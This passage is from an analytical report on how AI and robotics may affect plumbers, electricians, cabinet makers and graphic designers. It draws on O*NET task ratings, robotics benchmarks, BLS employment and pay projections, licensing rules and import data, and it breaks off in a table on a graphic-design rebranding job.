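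The forecasts differ on whether AI could do a 30-year-old office worker's whole job within a year or two or only after most of a career. Neither predicts when jobs will be lost, which also depends on employers buying the systems, reorganising the work and accepting the risk of mistakes. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but much less sure about 2040. They could be right even if the earlier dates for AI's abilities are correct, especially where a job still requires a licence, customers want a person, or the work is physical and done in other people's homes.

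## Plumbers and electricians

Plumbers and electricians usually need a licence, and they do physical work in other people's buildings. AI can already take over much of their office work, such as answering enquiries and preparing quotes, but it can't mend a pipe or pull a cable through a wall. How long this protects their jobs depends partly on advances in robotics, and also on how much people build and how many others learn the trades.

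### A leak above the kitchen

O\*NET's entry for *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* lists 30 tasks and rates the importance of each out of 100. It covers household plumbers and the fitters who install pipes in factories and power plants. Shutting off the supply and laying underground pipes have the highest rating, 80. Replacing washers, mending broken pipes and clearing drains are rated only 66 as a group, probably because many fitters seldom do household repairs. About six of the 24 core tasks are mainly planning or paperwork, such as reading blueprints, choosing pipe sizes, estimating costs and keeping records. The list doesn't include answering calls from customers with leaks.

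Suppose a homeowner notices a brown stain on the kitchen ceiling, below the bathroom. The table lists the steps of the job, with invented but plausible times.

| Step | What the plumber does | Minutes | What AI can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | Takes the call, judges how urgent it is, books a visit | 10 | All of it |
| Travel | Drives there with the likely parts | 30 | Plan the route |
| Diagnosis | Runs the taps, shower and drain in turn and watches for the drip | 30 | Suggest causes and tests |
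| Quote | Prices the parts and time | 10 | Most of it |
| Access | Shuts off the water and cuts into the ceiling | 20 | None of it |
| Repair | Cuts out the bad section of pipe and fits a new one | 40 | None of it |
| Testing | Refills the pipe and checks the joint | 15 | Interpret a gauge reading |
| Sign-off | Explains the work, writes the record and invoice, answers for the result | 25 | Draft the paperwork |

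AI's help is easiest to misjudge in diagnosis. When the ceiling under a bathroom is damp, the timing of the leak helps identify its source. A supply pipe is always under pressure, so it leaks constantly, while a waste pipe leaks only when somebody empties the bath, and a worn seal around the shower tray leaks only when somebody showers. A chatbot can explain this and ask the homeowner to test each in turn, which might show that the bathroom needs only a new seal. But it can't press on the plaster to feel how far the damp has spread, and the plumber often learns the real cause only after opening the ceiling.

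If AI saves all ten minutes of the enquiry, five of the quote and 15 of the paperwork, the call takes 150 minutes instead of 180. The plumber can then do six calls in the time that five used to take. In a larger firm, though, the office manager does most of the work that takes up those 30 minutes, and the office manager's job is much more at risk from this software than the plumber's.

Access, repair and testing are bottleneck tasks, because the customer has nothing worth paying for until a person has done all three. They are also hard to separate from planning. A plumber who opens the ceiling may find that the pipe is lead or runs behind a joist, which changes the plan, the parts and the price. Working conditions add to the difficulty, since 21 percent of workers in the trade get into cramped, awkward positions every day and another 43 percent do so at least once a week, according to O\*NET.

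Faster calls could still mean fewer plumbers. Cheaper repairs might persuade people to fix a dripping tap sooner, but they wouldn't increase the number of burst pipes. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the formula in the previous section gives about 9 percent fewer plumbers for a saving of one sixth. The trade has roughly half a million workers and about 42,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave, so turnover could absorb a fall of that size in little more than a year.

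### Wiring a new building

O\*NET has a shorter list of 21 tasks for electricians, and two of them share the top importance score of 91. One is preparing sketches or following blueprints to decide where the wiring goes and make sure it meets building codes. The other is running conduit (protective tubing) through walls and pulling cable through it. AI affects the planning and the installation very differently.

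For the wiring of a new house, software can count the sockets and lights on the builder's drawings, measure the cable runs and produce a price. AI does most of this step, though an electrician should look for anything the drawings leave out. AI can also propose a circuit layout and check it against the code. In that step it assists the electrician, who has to decide whether to trust the layout and is responsible for it. Careful checking matters more on new wiring than on a repair, because a mistake in the plan for one flat may be repeated in forty.

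An electrician wiring a building while the walls are open has easier access than a plumber under a bathroom, but still has to fix boxes to the studs, pull the cable and connect it. Almost all of this is handwork, and 96 percent of electricians told O\*NET that they use their hands continually or almost continually. Software can compare a meter reading with the permitted limit and fill in the test sheet, but a person has to switch off the right circuit and put the probes on the right terminals. Someone with a licence then signs for the work, and a local inspector usually comes to check it.

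AI saves a smaller share of the time when an electrician wires a new house than when a plumber fixes a leak. If the wiring takes 80 hours, and ten of those go on the estimate, layout and paperwork, halving those ten saves about 6 percent. A chatbot can't do the other 70 hours of work. But that work is more orderly than the plumber's, with new materials and known dimensions, so it is better suited to robots and factory assembly.

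Repairing an old electrical installation is more like repairing a plumbing leak. To find a fault, an electrician may disconnect a circuit halfway along, test both halves, and repeat this in whichever half has the fault. AI can suggest where to divide the circuit next, but it has no information about a junction box that a previous owner buried behind the tiles.

When O\*NET asked electricians how automated their job was, 93 percent answered "not at all automated". This is good evidence of how little the work is automated now, but not of how long that will last.

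### What robots can do

To replace a plumber or electrician, a machine would need to do the physical steps in order, in a place it had never seen. In recent tests, robots are now good at some short tasks. The simulation results for short and long jobs are figures Nordqvist took from Stanford's AI Index. Three more results are Google DeepMind's own for its Gemini Robotics 2 model, as reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. DeepMind announced a newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid.

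| Test | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 18 short handling tasks (RLBench) | Simulation | 89.4% |
| Long household jobs (2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge) | Simulated homes | 12.4% |
| Ten household and industrial tasks, best language model | Simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 attempts |
| Unscrewing a light bulb, Gemini Robotics 2 | Humanoid robot | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb, Gemini Robotics 2 | Humanoid robot | 36% |
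| Picking objects up from the floor, Gemini Robotics 2 | Humanoid robot | 45.7% |
| Picking and packing car parts, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Mercedes-Benz production lines | 96% |

Accumulated errors would explain most of the gap between 89.4 and 12.4 percent. A robot that gets each step right 89.4 percent of the time and can't undo a mistake will complete a 20-step job only about 11 percent of the time. The two tests used different tasks, so the close match with 12.4 percent is partly luck. Even at 96 percent per step, a 30-step job would succeed less than a third of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better, so learning to recover probably matters more for repair work than another point or two of accuracy.

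The light bulb result is the most relevant to plumbers. Removing a bulb takes only a grip and a turn, but installing one requires lining up two threads by feel and stopping at the right tightness. Many plumbing joints require the same skill, and a crossed thread on a water pipe can flood a house. These scores come from an earlier model than the one at Mercedes-Benz, so the newer model may score higher.

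The best model in the humanoid test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, is a general-purpose system that was not built for that robot. In its own robotics tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they try to control a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. AI's ability to plan a repair is therefore advancing separately from robots' ability to do the physical work, which lags behind.

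A result from a car factory does not carry over to the crawl space under a house. In the factory, engineers choose the lighting and put parts within the robot's reach, the robot repeats the same movement thousands of times, and someone picks up any part it drops. To work under a house, the robot would first have to get there, perhaps down a flight of stairs and through a hatch. It would then have to loosen a decades-old, painted-over fitting without room to see its own hand, using enough force to turn the nut but not so much that it breaks the pipe.

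A robot's cost is also harder to recover in repair work than in a factory. A factory robot can do one task all day, which spreads its cost over thousands of parts. A repair robot might do four or five jobs a day at different addresses, and if a person has to drive it there and wait, the firm saves very little.

Building sites are less controlled than factories but more controlled than crawl spaces, and robots already work on some of them. The toolmaker Hilti sells a robot that drills holes in ceilings using a digital building plan, and Dusty Robotics makes one that prints the layout of walls and services on a bare floor. These machines take over important tasks in both trades. On the plumbers' list, marking where pipes and openings go is rated 79 for importance, and anchoring pipe supports to the ceiling is rated 73. Both robots need large flat surfaces and an accurate plan, so they suit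 a hospital or an office block far better than a terraced house.

A trial in ordinary occupied houses that the robot had not seen before would be more convincing evidence that robots had begun to do repair work than better scores in simulation, which would not be enough. The trial would count only completed repairs and report every leak and every time a remote operator took over. A company that sold repairs at a fixed price and paid for the damage when one failed would be even stronger evidence, because it would be risking its own money on the robot. Robots would probably affect electricians on large new sites first, and plumbers doing repairs some years later.

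### Demand, pay and shortages

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects both trades to grow faster than the 3.5 percent it projects for all jobs between 2025 and 2035. In the table, the plumbers' projections come from Nordqvist's account of the BLS figures, and the electricians' come from BLS itself. The pay figures for both trades are from the 2025 edition of the BLS profile *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*.

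| | Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | Electricians |
|---|---|---|
| Projected growth, 2025–35 | +7% | +9% |
| New jobs over the decade | 34,500 | 75,900 |
| Openings per year | 42,000 | 72,700 |
| Median pay, May 2024 | $62,970 | $62,350 |

Growth accounts for only about a tenth of the openings. The rest come from people retiring or moving to other work, so a young electrician's prospects depend more on the age of the workforce than on the boom. The projections also change. A year earlier, the same plumbers' profile projected 4 percent growth for 2024 to 2034.

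Part of the job growth for electricians comes from AI. BLS expects the data centres that run AI to raise demand for electricity, which means upgrading the national grid and connecting new power plants to it. AI complements electricians here by creating construction work, regardless of how well they use AI themselves.

In some places the boom has pushed up pay considerably. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG, which found that pay at electrical contractors working on offices, factories and data centres rose 6.7 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, against 2.6 percent at those working on houses. That was the widest gap since at least 2000. In the 12 states building the most data centres, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose by nearly 7 percent a year over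 two years, against about 4 percent for all industries nationwide.

Abilene, Texas, is an extreme case. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) summarises a CNBC report in which the master electrician Scotty Wristen said that data centres pay at least triple what a local firm can offer, and that one company had lost 42 workers in a day. The pay figure comes from Wristen alone and may include overtime and living expenses. A construction economist told Osmonbekov that data centre developers are willing to pay for both.

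The boom is hard to see in the typical electrician's pay. The median was $63,190 in May 2025, only 1.3 percent more than a year earlier, while the median for all workers rose by 3 percent. The survey behind these figures pools about three years of responses, so changes appear slowly, and most of KPMG's increases may be too recent to show up. But a national boom big enough to raise pay across the trade should have raised the median more.

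Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America's AI Data Center Hotspots* uses payroll data from more than 400,000 small and medium-sized businesses up to December 2025. It compares pay in the 10 percent of counties with the most data centre capacity to pay in all other counties. Plumbers and pipefitters earned about 20 percent more in the high-capacity counties, probably because the computers need elaborate water cooling. Electricians earned 2.5 percent less there.

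Gusto suggests that its records miss the large unionised contractors who wire data centres, which would fit KPMG's figures. If so, electricians gain by moving from a small firm to a large one. The 20 percent premium for plumbers is also uncertain. Across seven building trades, the premium fell from 7.1 to 5.8 percent after Gusto adjusted for living costs, job mix and company size, but it published no adjusted figure for plumbers alone. Data centres may also be built in counties where pay was already high.

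Employers say there is a shortage of workers. The Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade body, estimated in January that the US construction industry as a whole needed 349,000 more workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. The estimate assumes that each extra billion dollars of building spending creates about 3,450 jobs, so its accuracy depends on the spending forecast. Voltgrid News reports that about a fifth of electricians are over 55 and that most of the hiring in 2026 would replace people who retire.

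In a September survey, an average of 47 percent of homebuilders reported shortages across nine trades, more than during the housing boom of 2004 to 2006. Yet residential contractors cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November, while non-residential contractors added 80,600, according to Osmonbekov. Employers who badly need electricians would normally raise pay, but pay for residential electrical work has risen more slowly than pay in general. Homebuilders seem to be short of workers at the wage they can afford, because high mortgage rates limit what buyers will pay for a house. Electricians benefit from this kind of shortage only if they are willing to move.

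### Licences and liability

Most US states license both trades. Plumbers and electricians usually serve an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, then take an exam to reach journey level, which lets them work unsupervised. A plumber can become a master after several more years and another exam, and some states require master status to run a contracting business. Plumbers may also need a separate licence to work on gas lines, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Electricians are tested on the National Electrical Code and may have to take further courses whenever it changes. O\*NET lists keeping their licence current as a core task, with an importance score of 83.

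Licensing rules stop an AI system from formally taking over a job, since software can't take the exam or hold the licence, but they place fewer limits on how much of the work it does. A licensed electrician can let software design the circuits and write the report, as long as the electrician signs for them. Many states also let homeowners do some work on their own houses, so they can use a good chatbot instead of hiring a tradesperson for the simplest repairs.

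Liability is a more durable barrier than licensing rules, because it would remain even if those rules were relaxed. Faulty wiring can start a fire years after it is installed, and the owner and the insurer will want to know who was responsible. A robot company could accept that responsibility, as driverless taxi companies do for their cars, but it would need enough experience to price the risk. A few hundred trials would provide little of that experience, because repairs in old houses can go wrong in so many ways.

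Licensing protects helpers and apprentices less, since they work under somebody else's licence. Some states cap the number of apprentices for each licensed worker, which limits how many more one person could supervise with AI's help. Without a cap, the customer's protection depends on how carefully one licensed worker checks the work of several others.

### How safe the trades are

Many people have concluded from this that the trades are safe. In Axios' *Blue-collar revenge*, published in 2025, the television host Mike Rowe says that AI threatens the jobs of coders but not those of welders, plumbers or electricians. Rowe is right in the narrow sense that a chatbot can't do the trades' work, and his claim has held up well since.

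Brookings' *The AI durability of built environment careers* examined 148 occupations in construction, design and engineering, with 17.3 million workers. It found that 83.6 percent of these workers are in jobs with below-average exposure to AI, and 73.8 percent are in jobs, including electrician, that AI should mostly complement. To estimate how much AI would complement each job, it used theta, the same judgement-based score that Statistics Canada used for its 19 trades.

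Brookings also reports that the more complementary jobs pay better, with a median of $69,491 against $52,400, and links this to workers' use of AI. The link is doubtful, because the responsibility and long training that raise theta were raising pay long before AI. Brookings expects AI-driven robots to make "almost certain inroads" into building work. Four other threats could come sooner.

Prefabrication moves work off the site. A factory can assemble a whole bathroom with its pipes in place, or cut and label the wiring for an entire floor, so that a crew only has to connect the pieces. Factory workers can already do this with jigs, without any advance in robotics, and cheaper machines would extend it. Somebody still has to make the connections, and most buildings already exist. These limits strongly protect a plumber who does repairs, but they give fairly little protection to an electrician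 who works only on new blocks of flats, where the repetition that makes a job profitable also makes it easy to move indoors. A large site might need half as many electricians even if every task stayed on the O\*NET list.

AI guidance could let less trained workers do harder jobs. A helper wearing a camera could show a fault to an AI system and follow its instructions, with a master plumber available by phone to several helpers at once. Autor and Thompson argue that when software takes over the expert part of a job, more people can do it, so employment rises and pay falls. Whether this happens in plumbing and electrical work depends on how much of the expertise is knowing the code and diagnosing faults, much of which AI could supply, and how much is manual skill, which still takes apprentices years of practice.

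Both trades need both kinds of knowledge, but AI guidance probably helps more in electrical work, where the code is long and detailed and many symptoms can be measured with a meter. Electrical mistakes are also more dangerous, so states have good reason to keep licensing strict. Plumbing has more small jobs that a handyman can do without much risk. I expect AI guidance to shorten training and lower pay for routine work first, and to reduce the number of skilled workers much later.

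Office workers who lose their jobs may also move into the trades. The 40 occupations at the top of Microsoft's list of jobs suited to chatbots employ about 11 million Americans, Axios reports, compared with about 1.3 million plumbers and electricians. Nobody expects all of those office workers to lose their jobs, but if 2 percent retrained for one of these trades, that would be 220,000 people, twice the number of new jobs that BLS projects for both trades together over the decade.

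The 220,000 would not arrive all at once, because apprenticeships take years, places are limited, and few 45-year-old accountants can live on a first-year apprentice's wage. Spread over ten years, they would fill less than a fifth of the annual openings. School leavers who choose a trade over an office career are probably the larger source of competition, though a less noticeable one. NAHB's *Young Adults Report More Interest in the Construction Trades* (2026), a survey by the homebuilders' association, found that this interest is growing. Competition from school leavers would put pressure on starting pay before it affected anyone with a master's licence. For now, the trade could use the recruits because so many electricians are near retirement.

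A building slump is the nearest threat, and it has partly begun. Construction spending in June 2026 was 3.2 percent lower than a year before, the eleventh consecutive year-over-year decline, according to KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026). The cost of materials and other inputs rose 7.1 percent over the same period, so the volume of building probably fell by closer to a tenth. By October, KPMG's *Data center construction leads* (2026) was describing data centres as the base for growth in construction.

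This work depends on data centre construction, which could fall. The KPMG economist Yelena Maleyev (2026) sees the greater risk in 2028 and beyond, because of long waits for a grid connection, rising energy costs and local opposition. Three quarters of voters now say they don't want a data centre in their community, and the incoming governor of Texas has called for a statewide halt to new ones, Voltgrid News reports. It is also uncertain whether the computers will earn back their cost. A partner at the consulting firm Bain says that four factors will have to go right to justify the investment (Obando, 2026, *A $6 trillion question hangs over the AI construction boom*).

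Repair work is the best protection against a slump. A homeowner can put off a new bathroom for years but has to fix a burst pipe, and buildings put up in a boom will need maintenance after it ends. Plumbers who do repairs are therefore better protected than those who moved into cooling systems for the 20 percent premium. Electricians have more to lose, since much of their recent gain came from large non-residential projects. The grid work that BLS expects should limit their losses, because homes, factories and wind farms also need grid connections.

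Electricians face risks whether AI succeeds or fails. If AI disappoints its investors, data centre construction slows and electricians lose work, even though no machine can do it. If AI succeeds, construction continues, but so does the pressure from robots, guidance systems and office workers moving into the trade. A plumber who mends leaks in old houses gains less from the boom and is much less affected by how it ends.

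## Cabinet makers

Machines began doing some of cabinet makers' work decades before AI did, because a machine that only follows stored instructions can cut flat, standard boards in a workshop.

O\*NET OnLine's *Cabinetmakers and Bench Carpenters* lists 20 tasks, starting with checking the dimensions and fit of pieces and ending with programming computers to run machinery. Fifty-five percent of these workers use their hands continually or almost continually, compared with 96 percent of electricians.

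The entry also covers very different jobs. Its job titles include cabinet assembler as well as cabinetmaker, and its apprenticeships include violin maker and pipe organ builder. O\*NET puts the usual training for the occupation at between a few days and a year, which is reasonable for an assembler but far too short for a violin maker.

### One kitchen, two shops

Suppose a family wants new cabinets in the kitchen of an old house. One wall is 118 inches long, and the corner at its end is two degrees out of square.

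If the family buys from a factory, a salesperson enters the room's measurements into a design program and the family picks a style. The software works out the parts, arranges them on standard sheets of board with as little waste as possible, and creates a cutting file. A worker loads a sheet onto a CNC (computer numerical control) router, a machine that moves a spinning cutter along the paths in the file. The router cuts out the parts and drills the holes for hinges and shelves. Another worker feeds the parts through an edge-bander, which glues a thin strip over the raw edges and trims it. People then assemble the boxes, fit the hinges and drawers, check for damage and pack everything.

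Ready-made "stock" cabinets generally come in widths three inches apart, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Wooden Cabinets and Vanities from China* (2025). On a 118-inch wall, they can fill 117 inches, and an installer covers the last inch with a strip of wood.

In a custom shop, one cabinet maker may do the whole job. On the first visit, the cabinet maker finds a crooked corner where a square cabinet 24 inches deep would leave a gap of about 0.8 inches at the front, and plans for it. The cabinet maker then draws the design, talks the family out of a drawer that would hit the oven door, and picks boards whose grain will run unbroken across a row of drawers. After cutting, assembling and finishing the cabinets, the same person installs them. To close the gap at the wall, the cabinet maker holds a strip of wood against the plaster, traces the wall's bumps onto it in pencil,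 and planes the strip to the line.

Real shops differ less than these two do. American factories make most of their stock cabinets to order, and the Commission declined to treat stock, semi-custom and custom cabinets as separate markets because their sizes and styles overlap so much. A custom shop can also own a router or buy panels that another firm has cut.

### What each machine took over

For cabinets made from flat panels, the router does almost all of three O\*NET tasks: marking out parts, cutting them to size and boring holes. Other machines and methods took over smaller shares of the work.

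| Technology | Work it took over | Skills it made more valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Drawing each part, listing materials, much of the estimating | Knowing how a cabinet goes together, helping a customer choose |
| CNC router | Marking out, sawing panels, drilling, repeated shaping | Choosing cutters, planning the order of cuts, spotting a fault before it ruins a sheet |
| Edge-bander | Gluing and trimming edges by hand | Setting up and adjusting the machine |
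| Flat-pack fittings | Making joints, and often the assembly itself | Designing parts that a customer can put together |

Matching grain, fitting a cabinet to a crooked wall, repairing old furniture and installing kitchens remain mostly manual. Some of the skill cabinet makers once used to judge wood by feel now goes into monitoring machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Woodworkers* profile includes listening for unusual sounds and watching for excessive vibration among the duties.

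The router changed the two jobs in opposite ways. In the factory, it took over the accurate cutting that used to take years to learn, leaving loading and assembly, which new workers can learn quickly. In the custom shop, it took over repetitive box-making and left fitting, choosing wood and dealing with customers. Autor and Thompson describe a similar split among clerks. Inventory clerks lost the expert part of their job, as the factory workers did, while accounting clerks lost the easy part, as the custom cabinet makers did.

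Suppose a custom kitchen takes 160 hours by hand, 40 of them spent marking, sawing and drilling panels. If a router cuts those 40 hours to eight, the job takes 128 hours, and the cabinet maker can finish five kitchens in the time four used to take. A factory that saves the same time has less reason to keep the people who did the sawing, because operating the router doesn't require their skill.

New computer tasks have replaced only some of the lost work. Designing on a screen and programming machines are near the bottom of the O\*NET list, probably because one person can prepare enough files to keep a router and several assemblers busy.

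### Employment since 1900

The Census Bureau counted 36,000 American cabinet makers in 1900, 63,000 in 1930 and 78,000 in 1950. Cabinet makers were about 12 in every 10,000 workers in 1900 and 13 in 1950, so the arrival of electric saws and sanders did not shrink their share of the workforce. By 1970 the count had fallen to 70,000, or about 9 in every 10,000 workers.

Later figures come from an annual survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* gives 125,220 cabinetmakers and bench carpenters, and later editions give 128,730 in May 2007 and 81,260 in May 2011. Figures from 2015 on come from WageDex's *Cabinetmakers and Bench Carpenters Salary*, which republishes the survey.

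| Year | Jobs | Change since the row above | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 125,220 | | Housing boom |
| 2007 | 128,730 | +3% | End of the boom |
| 2011 | 81,260 | −37% | After the housing crash |
| 2015 | 93,650 | +15% | Recovery |
| 2018 | 102,100 | +9% | Highest point since the crash |
| 2022 | 95,980 | −6% | Cabinet demand near its peak |
| 2025 | 77,170 | −20% | Housing slowdown |

The census and employer figures don't form a single series because the census asked households about their work, the employer survey asks firms to classify their staff, and the official definition of the occupation has changed.

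Employment estimates differ widely between surveys. Data USA's *Cabinetmakers & bench carpenters*, which uses household data, puts the workforce at 44,269 in 2024, little more than half the employer figure. The household figure fell by 3 percent from 45,650 in 2014, while the employer figure fell by around 15 percent over the same decade. Self-employment can't explain the lower household count, because including self-employed people should make it larger.

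Many factory workers whom employers record as cabinet makers may describe themselves in household surveys as assemblers or machine operators. If so, employment has held up much better among people who call themselves cabinet makers than in the factory jobs grouped with them. That would fit the two-shop example well, but household surveys reach few people in such a small occupation, so the steady count may be partly due to chance.

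BLS projects that employment of cabinet makers, including the self-employed, will fall 3 percent, from 81,800 in 2025 to 79,400 in 2035. It expects 18,100 openings a year for woodworkers of every kind, all to replace workers who leave.

The projected decline looks too small. A year earlier, BLS projected that the occupation would lose about 1,400 of its 86,000 jobs in the ten years from 2024. Its 2025 figure was already 4,200 lower, three times the loss projected for the whole decade. Some of that drop is survey noise, and BLS intends its projections to capture long-term structural change, not every housing slump. Even so, the current projection will hold only if the recent decline stops almost at once.

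### Machines, flat packs, imports and housing

Housing explains the timing of the largest losses. People buy cabinets when they build or renovate, and more than a third of the jobs disappeared in the four years around the housing crash, while routers spread more gradually. But after seven years of recovery, employment in 2018 was still a fifth below its 2007 level, which suggests that something besides housing had also reduced the need for cabinet makers.

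The latest fall also began with weaker demand. American cabinet producers told the Commission that renovation peaked in late 2021 and new construction in April 2022. Their factories ran at 62.8 percent of capacity in 2024, so few producers had reason to hire.

Part of the decline came from outside the kitchen trade. Around Elkhart, Indiana, where manufacturers build many of America's motor homes and caravans, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 3,550 cabinet makers in May 2022 and 1,840 a year later. Estimates for a single area are rough, but this drop accounts for more than a fifth of the national loss that year. Such a sudden fall suggests that manufacturers lost orders.

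Imports have taken a growing share of the work, and tariffs mostly shifted them from China to other countries. The United States put anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on Chinese cabinets in April 2020. Imports from China fell from $924 million in 2019 to $20.5 million in 2024, but those from other countries rose from $666 million to $2.3 billion, with Vietnam, Canada, Malaysia and Italy the largest sources. Total imports rose by 46 percent, before allowing for inflation. In 2024 they made up about 35 percent of the market by value, though the true share is probably somewhat lower because fewer American producers reported their sales than in the original investigation.

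Flat packs reduce the work needed per cabinet, wherever the parts are made. The Commission found that assembling imported flat packs took fewer workers and less technical expertise than making and finishing the parts. It therefore did not count American firms that only assemble these kits as part of the domestic industry.

No available figure shows how many jobs were lost to each cause, and the causes are linked. Customers can assemble flat-pack furniture with a screwdriver because machines drill every hole in the right place. Flat boxes are also cheap to ship overseas, so accurate drilling helps imports too. The jobs lost to machines therefore can't be cleanly separated from those lost to trade.

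BLS projects a decline in woodworking jobs and attributes it mainly to automation, especially CNC machines. It expects home renovation to support some of the jobs, but doesn't estimate how much each factor matters.

### Who gains

The typical cabinet maker who kept a job has done fairly well. Median pay rose 30.4 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5 percent for the median occupation, according to WageDex. At $46,680, it was still below the $50,980 median for all workers.

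Among cabinet makers who are employees, pay near the bottom almost doubled between 2007 and 2025, while pay near the top rose by 44 percent. In 2007, the worst-paid tenth earned $18,130 or less and the best-paid tenth earned at least $44,260. O\*NET OnLine's *National Wages 51-7011.00* lists the 2025 thresholds as $35,650 and $63,720. If machines mainly made the best craft workers more valuable, pay at the top should have risen faster than pay at the bottom.

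Some of this may only reflect low-paid jobs disappearing. Low pay also rose quickly in many American jobs after the pandemic. The figures also leave out owners of small custom shops, who are the most likely to have gained from the router. MyFuture's *Cabinetmakers and Bench Carpenters* reports that 22.75 percent of the occupation is self-employed.

Sales figures weakly support the idea that custom work is holding up better. The Kitchen Cabinet Manufacturers Association collects monthly figures from about 50 companies, and the trade news site Woodworking Network reports them in *Cabinet industry ends 2025 on decline*, *Cabinet sales down compared to February 25, up from January* (2026), *April cabinet sales decline* (2026) and *May cabinet sales continue decline* (2026).

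| Sales compared with a year earlier | Custom | Semi-custom | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | +7.1% | −1.9% | −9.5% |
| February 2026 | −12.5% | −7.0% | −10.6% |
| April 2026 | +13.7% | −10.2% | −6.0% |
| May 2026 | −1.1% | −10.8% | −11.9% |

Custom cabinets did best in three of the four months and worst in the other. Craft skill is one possible explanation, but buyers of custom cabinets also tend to be richer and may care less about mortgage rates. The survey includes large manufacturers, whose custom kitchens may come off a production line.

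Employers are willing to pay for skill. The trade magazine Window + Door reports that training has become woodworking manufacturers' top planned investment for 2026, ahead of every type of machinery. It also reports that productivity, quality and consistency have overtaken labour shortages as the main reasons to automate. This is less reassuring, because automation meant to raise productivity may replace existing workers rather than fill vacancies.

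The evidence that machines have replaced some cabinet makers is much better than the evidence that they have complemented others. Factory jobs have declined, partly because of machines. A custom cabinet maker with a router can do more, but employment and pay figures don't yet show that such workers have benefited as a group.

### What AI adds

Cabinet makers have low exposure to chatbots. Frey and Osborne gave them a 0.92 probability of automation in 2013, but that estimate concerned an earlier kind of machine. AI could still change the trade by producing drawings, programming machines, inspecting parts and guiding robots.

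Few home builders, who buy many kitchens, used AI to design projects or run automated equipment in mid-2025. The National Association of Home Builders' *Builders’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 20 percent used it for advertising and marketing and 11 percent to analyse markets or plan projects, but under 5 percent used it for any of ten other functions, including those two. Cabinet shops may differ, and AI tools have improved a good deal since, so these figures are only a rough starting point.

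Drawing is the easiest use of AI to imagine. A family can photograph its kitchen, describe what it wants and get a picture in a minute, which spares the cabinet maker some sketching and perhaps an early visit. Turning the picture into something buildable is harder. A 1 percent error in the length of a 118-inch wall is more than an inch, enough to stop the last cabinet from fitting, so somebody still has to measure the room, usually with a laser.

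**Machine programming** could matter most. Factories gain little, since their design software has long produced cutting files for standard boxes. A custom shop makes odd pieces, such as a curved end panel, and each may need its own program. Using the router pays only if the shop makes enough copies to recover the programming time:

*break-even number of pieces* = *programming time* / (*hand time per piece* − *machine time per piece*)

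Suppose, with invented times, that a piece takes 20 minutes by hand and five on a CNC router. If programming the router takes an hour, it breaks even at four pieces. If AI cuts the programming to 15 minutes, including a careful check, it breaks even at one. In general, faster programming makes smaller runs worth machining. CNC machines took over repetitive work, and AI could make it worthwhile to use them for one-off pieces too.

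This is realistic because programming is done on a screen. A shop should still simulate the cut first, since a wrong path can drive the cutter into a clamp.

**Visual inspection** is relevant to the first task on the O\*NET list. A camera can compare a panel with its drawing or find a scratch, and on a factory line it can inspect every piece. Whether two boards look good side by side is less clear-cut, because it depends partly on the customer's taste. AI could sort boards by colour and grain and leave the final choice to a person.

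Robots already load panels in some large factories. They need little AI for this because each sheet arrives flat and in the same place. AI helps more with mixed parts and with sanding shaped doors, where the robot has to follow a surface without wearing through it. Gemini Robotics' 96 percent success with car parts suggests that sorting and packing cabinet parts is within reach. Cost is the more immediate obstacle. In a 2026 industry survey, 62 percent of firms planned to invest less than $250,000 over three years, according to Woodworking Network's *Woodworkers focus on training, sales to navigate housing headwinds*. Many of them would struggle to afford both a robot and a new router.

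Loading, sanding and inspection are mostly factory tasks, so AI threatens the same workers that the router did. Cheaper programming also affects custom shops, where the outcome depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Few families will buy a second kitchen, but some might choose a custom kitchen over a semi-custom one, since the two overlap so much. Custom makers could then take work from people in cabinet factories and from competitors who still cut everything by hand, even if the total number of kitchens stayed the same.

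As machining gets cheaper, more of the value lies in measuring the room and fitting the cabinets, work that carpenters also do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes installing kitchen cabinets in carpenters' work, and projects that carpenters' employment will grow by 4 percent by 2035. Their median pay is $60,580, about 30 percent more than cabinet makers earn. A cabinet maker who switches to full-time fitting may therefore be counted as one fewer cabinet maker and one more carpenter.

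## Graphic designers

Graphic designers looked nearly safe from automation in Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking. They looked less safe after image generators reached the public in 2022. Designers are skilled workers, and most jobs at their level require a bachelor's degree and several years' experience, according to O\*NET. Their median pay in 2025 was $62,960, almost the same as electricians'. But designers need no licence and do little physical work. Exposure scores that cover only language models understate how much of their job AI can attempt.

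### One rebranding, step by step

Suppose a bakery is about to open its third shop and wants a new name and logo, with matching signs, paper bags, website header and social media posts. The table divides the job into six steps and links them to tasks from O\*NET's list of 19, with each task's importance score in brackets.

| Step | Matching O\*NET tasks | What AI can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
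| Brief | Conferring with clients (82), researching the target audience (81) | Research customers and rivals, suggest questions, write up the meeting |
| Concepts | Creating designs and sample layouts (88), generating new images (87) | Produce dozens of candidate logos in minutes |
| Variants | Arranging pictures and text and choosing type (90), developing graphics for products, logos and websites (89) | Most of it, for ordinary formats |
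| Client revisions | Reviewing final layouts (91), discussing sketches and changing them (75) | Make any change the client can describe exactly |
| Final files | Preparing digital files for printing (86), assembling layouts for the printer (78) | Export most files, with a person checking them |
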